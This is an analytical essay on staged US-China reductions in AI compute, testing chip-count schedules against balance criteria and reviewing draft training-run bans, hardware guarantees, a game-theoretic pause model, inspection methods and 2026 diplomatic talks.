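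Compute seems the best unit for writing obligations, because inspectors can count chips and watch their owners destroy them. It is a much worse measure of who is ahead. On late-2026 figures, the United States leads by about 7 to 1 in compute and by a few months in models, and neither lead can be calculated from the other. The compute lead is harder to lose quickly, because China would need years to build chip factories, while a thief could steal model weights in an afternoon.

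## Drafting and testing a staged AI reduction

A drafter can measure AI reductions in chips, but a chip count does not show whether a reduction schedule is balanced. Suppose one bloc, the leader, has 10 million H100-equivalents and another, the follower, has 2.5 million. These numbers are illustrative, and the 4 to 1 ratio is smaller than the estimated American lead over China. Suppose also that neither bloc is adding chips, and that training a frontier model (one that matches the best in the world) takes 2 million of them.

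A 30 percent cut leaves the leader with 7 million chips and the follower with 1.75 million. The ratio stays at 4 to 1, but only the leader can still train a frontier model. Equal percentage cuts would have hurt NATO in the same way, because it was closer to the minimum it needed.

The threshold is less strict for chips than for divisions. An army has to cover its whole front at once, whereas 1.75 million chips can do the work of 2 million by running 14 percent longer, which adds about two weeks to a three-month training run. The threshold matters more when other uses compete for the chips. If the follower needs half its chips to serve customers, it had only 1.25 million for training even before the cut. A drafter therefore has to know what each side uses its chips for as well as how many it has.

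### How better methods offset a cut

Better training methods could offset such a cut within months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, 70 percent of the chips can do the original work after about four months:

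months to offset the cut = 12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.9

The estimate dates from 2024 and averages over earlier years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. AI systems now do some of the research, so the current rate may well be higher. The table shows how many months it takes to offset a cut at different rates.

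| Yearly gain in efficiency | 30 percent cut | 50 percent cut | 75 percent cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 6.2 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 times | 3.9 | 7.6 | 15.1 |
| 6 times | 2.4 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The two blocs' methods may also improve at different speeds. Suppose that in the year after a 30 percent cut, the leader's methods become three times as efficient and the follower's become twice as efficient. The leader's 7 million chips then do the work of 21 million, and the follower's 1.75 million do the work of 3.5 million. The effective ratio has risen from 4:1 to 6:1 without any cheating, but inspectors who counted chips would still report 4:1. The gap could also narrow, because the follower can copy methods that the leader had to invent.

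### Four schedules for the same two blocs

To compare schedules that trade one asset for another, suppose the leader's factories could make 8 million H100-equivalents a year and the follower's 400,000. Both sides' factories are idle during the freeze on new chips.

In the mixed package, the leader gives up half of its chips in exchange for the follower's promise not to build more chip factories. Under divide and choose, each bloc assigns 60 points to its own chips and 40 to its own factories, and the other bloc picks 10 points' worth to cut. The follower picks a quarter of the leader's factories, and the leader picks a sixth of the follower's chips, because these are what each fears most.

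| Schedule | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reduction | 10 million | 2.5 million | None |
| 30 percent cut | 7 million | 1.75 million | None |
| Equal ceiling | 2 million | 2 million | None |
| Mixed package | 5 million | 2.5 million | Follower builds no more chip factories |
| Divide and choose, one round | 10 million | 2.08 million | Leader loses a quarter of its factories |

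The next table applies the four readings of advantage from the missile example. For the war-outcome test, it assumes that being able to train frontier models affects who would win.

| Test | 30 percent cut | Equal ceiling | Mixed package | Divide and choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gap | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail on chips, pass on factories |
| War outcome | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Unclear |
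| Own security | Fail | Pass, if 2 million chips are enough for the leader's defence | Pass, if each side values the trade | Pass for one round |

The 30 percent cut has another weakness besides the threshold. If the agreement collapsed and the factories restarted, the leader could replace the 3 million chips it gave up in four and a half months, while the follower would need almost two years to replace its 750,000.

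Equal ceilings require the leader to give up 8 million chips and the follower half a million. Equal ceilings on missiles and divisions made each side give up a lead, but this leader is ahead in everything on the list and gets almost nothing in exchange. It would probably agree only if it feared something other than the follower. The schedule is at least easy to divide into steps, since the leader can cut to 2.5 million chips before the follower cuts any, without falling behind.

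The mixed package might appeal to the leader because the follower would give up new factories that would free it from foreign suppliers and export controls. But the follower's concession would take much longer to reverse. If the deal collapsed after two years, the leader could rebuild its 5 million chips in under eight months, while the follower would need several years to build the factories. The follower might ask for access to the leader's best models as compensation, but the leader might refuse for fear of distillation, and it could cut off any access it did grant within minutes.

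Divide and choose satisfies each bloc by its own values but widens the chip ratio to 4.8 to 1. The follower should also stop after one round, because a second would leave it with 1.875 million chips, below the threshold, even if it gave its chips all 100 points before the second round. The lists would also have to leave out model weights and training methods, which are a large part of what each side fears, because a bloc could give them up and still have them.

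### A draft ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft agreement would let the United States and China keep their chips but limit how they use them.

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
| --- | --- |
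| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed |

Developers have already passed the upper limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

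By the same calculation, if each bloc could use all its chips on one run, the follower would break the rule by passing 10²⁴ operations in under seven minutes, and the leader would do so in under two. The 4 to 1 ratio would therefore hardly affect what either bloc may train under the agreement, but it would matter again as soon as the agreement collapsed. Even while the agreement held, the leader could run four times as many copies of existing models.

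Scher and colleagues considered this risk. They estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still chose to leave the chips in place to preserve the benefits of current AI, and to rely on verification and enforcement to stop a breakout.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Without the ban, better methods could eventually make even consumer computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

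The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. This order helps maintain the balance, since neither country has to give up any capability at the start. But Scher and colleagues accept that the final agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and consider this loss justified. The agreement would fail the ratio test, and it passes the own-security test only if superintelligence is about as dangerous as they believe.

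### Guarantees built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) address the balance between states more directly in *Part III*, the last report in a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". They propose putting a small tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from doing forbidden work. They list seven "balance of power guarantees" that could keep one state from getting too far ahead, some of which would not need these processors.

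| Guarantee | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Cap the size of models, data sets or training runs | Methods keep improving, and a state can use its spare chips to improve them faster |
| Cap total compute in data centres | Methods keep improving |
| Cap the abilities of models | Tests that a state cannot cheat on are hard to design, and the side with more chips can run more copies |
| Share leading models | Automatic sharing would probably need a trusted third party |
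| Give each side a veto over the other's compute or training | A veto limited to risky training is hard to build |
| Do all frontier development in one joint project | Governments would have to give up their own programmes |
| Keep military forces at about their present size | AI might add military power without new equipment, for example through cyberattacks |

Sharing would fix a weakness of the mixed package. With the special processors, the follower could run the leader's model privately on its own chips without being able to extract the weights, and the leader could not withdraw the model later.

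The simplest veto would let each bloc switch off much of the other's compute by withholding a licence. Aarne and Petrie see it as a way for a lagging state to press the leader to slow down or share its technology, and do not expect states to use it regularly.

They contrast these guarantees with "sovereignty guarantees", under which a state may get ahead but promises not to threaten others, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Sovereignty guarantees are close to the own-security test, while the balance of power guarantees are closer to the ratio and war-outcome tests. Leading states would prefer to promise only sovereignty guarantees. A lagging state has good reason to refuse, because it might be too far behind to bargain by the time somebody invented an unforeseen weapon.

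Both blocs would have to trust the processors. One option is to put two in every device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also test random samples. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The worst case is a state that finds a flaw in all the devices and can block the update to fix it, because only that state would then be free of the rules.

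During implementation, the processors could enforce a limit continuously, and no state could rewrite the rules alone, so it would be hard to leave the agreement suddenly. But the states would first have to agree on which balance to preserve, which Aarne and Petrie concede could be difficult. The transition is also risky because, until the blocs had replaced, modified or registered their old chips, the leader would have four times as many chips outside the system as the follower.

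### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan asks how long a pause in AI development can last before one side does better by cheating. In his main example, two countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research for up to 36 months. The follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from what it learns from the leader.

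If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. That is twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. But both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. The leader therefore has less time to detect the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between the models hasn't changed.

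Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a successful pause, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for secretly getting ahead without an answer from its rival. Monitoring costs come off these payoffs. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. The chance of detection, p, that makes cheating no better than complying solves

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 2.5

so p is about 32 percent. When the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to reach that 32 percent sooner, which takes more monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's price, this buys enough monitoring only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

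| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of the monitoring needed | Does each country still gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation can hold until month 18.9 in this example. The date moves a lot when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
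| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The time for answering a secret advance by the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

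The model stops applying at 31.8 months. By then, the pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so cooperation does not necessarily fail at that point.

For comparison, Gan discusses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the pause his main example supports, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

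The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides the values behind them. He leaves out false alarms and the danger that inspections help an attacker. A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Many leaders would want a better chance of catching cheaters before they stopped developing AI.

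Gan's model treats balance during implementation as a question of time. The capability gap stays fixed throughout the pause, so neither side gains by that measure, but the follower's ability to break out grows every month because compute keeps growing. A freeze on new chips would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, as long as methods did not improve.

Cutting the follower's chips would lengthen that time. Gan gives a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. If the two blocs are six months apart and the leader trained its models with 10 million chips, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.0 months for a follower with 2.5 million chips and 9.2 months for one with 1.75 million. The 30 percent cut that pushes the follower below the frontier threshold would therefore also make a pause easier to police.

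### What inspectors could check at each step

The blocs could begin with measures that inspectors can already check and leave the harder ones for later. The assessments below are based on three reviews of verification methods.

| Step | What inspectors have to establish | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop adding chips | What the chip factories produce | Good, because there are so few |
| Declare existing chips | How many are in each known data centre | Good, if inspectors can go inside |
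| Search for undeclared chips | That there are no hidden data centres | Fair for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Destroy or switch off the surplus | That the chips no longer work | Good |
| Limit training on the remaining chips | What the chips are computing | Needs more research |
| Limit what models can do | That the tests are reliable and cover the right model | Poor |

Inspectors could start counting chips at once. The simplest method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip could also report its location by measuring how long it takes to answer servers around the world, but somebody who extracted its secret key could fake the answer.

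Hidden sites are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tries to hide it.

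A hidden site of 100,000 chips would add 4 percent to the follower's declared stock before any cuts and about 6 percent after a 30 percent cut, which is probably tolerable. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for. If the follower had them all, they would add 57 percent to the 1.75 million chips it declared after the cut, for a total of 2.75 million, which is more than it declared before the reduction.

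Checking what the remaining chips are doing requires more cooperation. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which each data centre records its work. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, then check that the data centre did not have enough time left over for a banned training run. The main weakness is that both sides have to trust the same computers. A government could also spread one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

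Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would let the blocs limit training without destroying chips, although an owner who expelled the inspectors could presumably restore the connections.

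Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could use the human sources with little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

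A treaty signed in 2026 could include a freeze on new chips and a supervised cut in declared chips. A limit on training runs would need inspectors with extensive access. Limits on what models can do should come last, because even a secure test is of little use if it does not measure the dangerous ability.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have not negotiated about reductions. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said the countries held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue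 on AI* (2026).

Later that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

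By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what kind of incident would call for an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The day after the meeting, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according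 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. McCloy and Zorin similarly left "military advantage" undefined.

Talks on reductions would need a balance test, but an incident channel does not, because neither side gives anything up. The talks would almost certainly have to cover export controls, which can by themselves change the ratio between the two sides.

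### Can the rule work when assets change every month?

A critic could argue that the balance criterion is unworkable for AI because the balance changes faster than diplomats can measure it. In the two-bloc example, the effective ratio grew from 4:1 to 6:1 in a year, or about 3.4 percent a month. If the blocs tolerated a change of 10 percent, the ratio would pass that limit in under three months, so the yearly steps of the 1962 American plan would be far too long.

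One reply is to apply the criterion to things that change more slowly, such as chips and factories. These are physical, so a freeze can hold their numbers steady while the blocs make the cuts. The United States took a similar approach in August 1962, when it amended its plan so that neither side could build new types of weapon. The blocs could also review the balance every three months and object only to a significant advantage, as the Commonwealth prime ministers suggested in 1961.

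This leaves out improvements in methods. In principle, the blocs could correct for them by adjusting the number of chips. To bring the effective ratio back to 4 to 1 after a year, the leader would have to cut its chips from 7 million to about 4.7 million. But each bloc keeps its best methods secret, and under this rule a bloc that admitted to finding better ones would have to give up chips.

The objection holds if "at no stage" is read strictly, but arms treaties did not meet that standard either. START allowed the Soviet Union to keep its lead in throw-weight for nearly seven years. A looser rule, with a margin for error and frequent reviews, could work for chips and factories, though a large advance in methods between reviews could still upset the balance.

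### Does a shared danger make relative advantage the wrong test?

The other objection is that advanced AI threatens both sides, so it matters little which is ahead. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop. If an uncontrolled AI system would harm everyone, a schedule that makes such a system less likely benefits both blocs, even if one falls behind. In Gan's simulations with pessimistic inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause.

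That result assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the other country's programme remains dangerous afterwards, the benefit is much smaller, and the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause rises from 7 percent to 79 percent.

Nuclear war also endangered both sides, yet the United States and the Soviet Union argued about relative advantage for decades. They had some reason to, because a state that disarms alone removes only part of the danger and may put itself at its rival's mercy. Scher and colleagues themselves say that an agreement must accommodate American and Chinese strategic interests.

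In Gan's model, a greater shared danger can also make cheating harder to deter. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than restart, so the follower has little to fear from being caught. At that level of risk, the threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

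The shared danger is a good reason for a government to accept some loss of relative position, as Scher and colleagues ask the United States to do. But one government may be more worried than the other, and it would need to know how much it was giving up, because its rival might take advantage of its caution.
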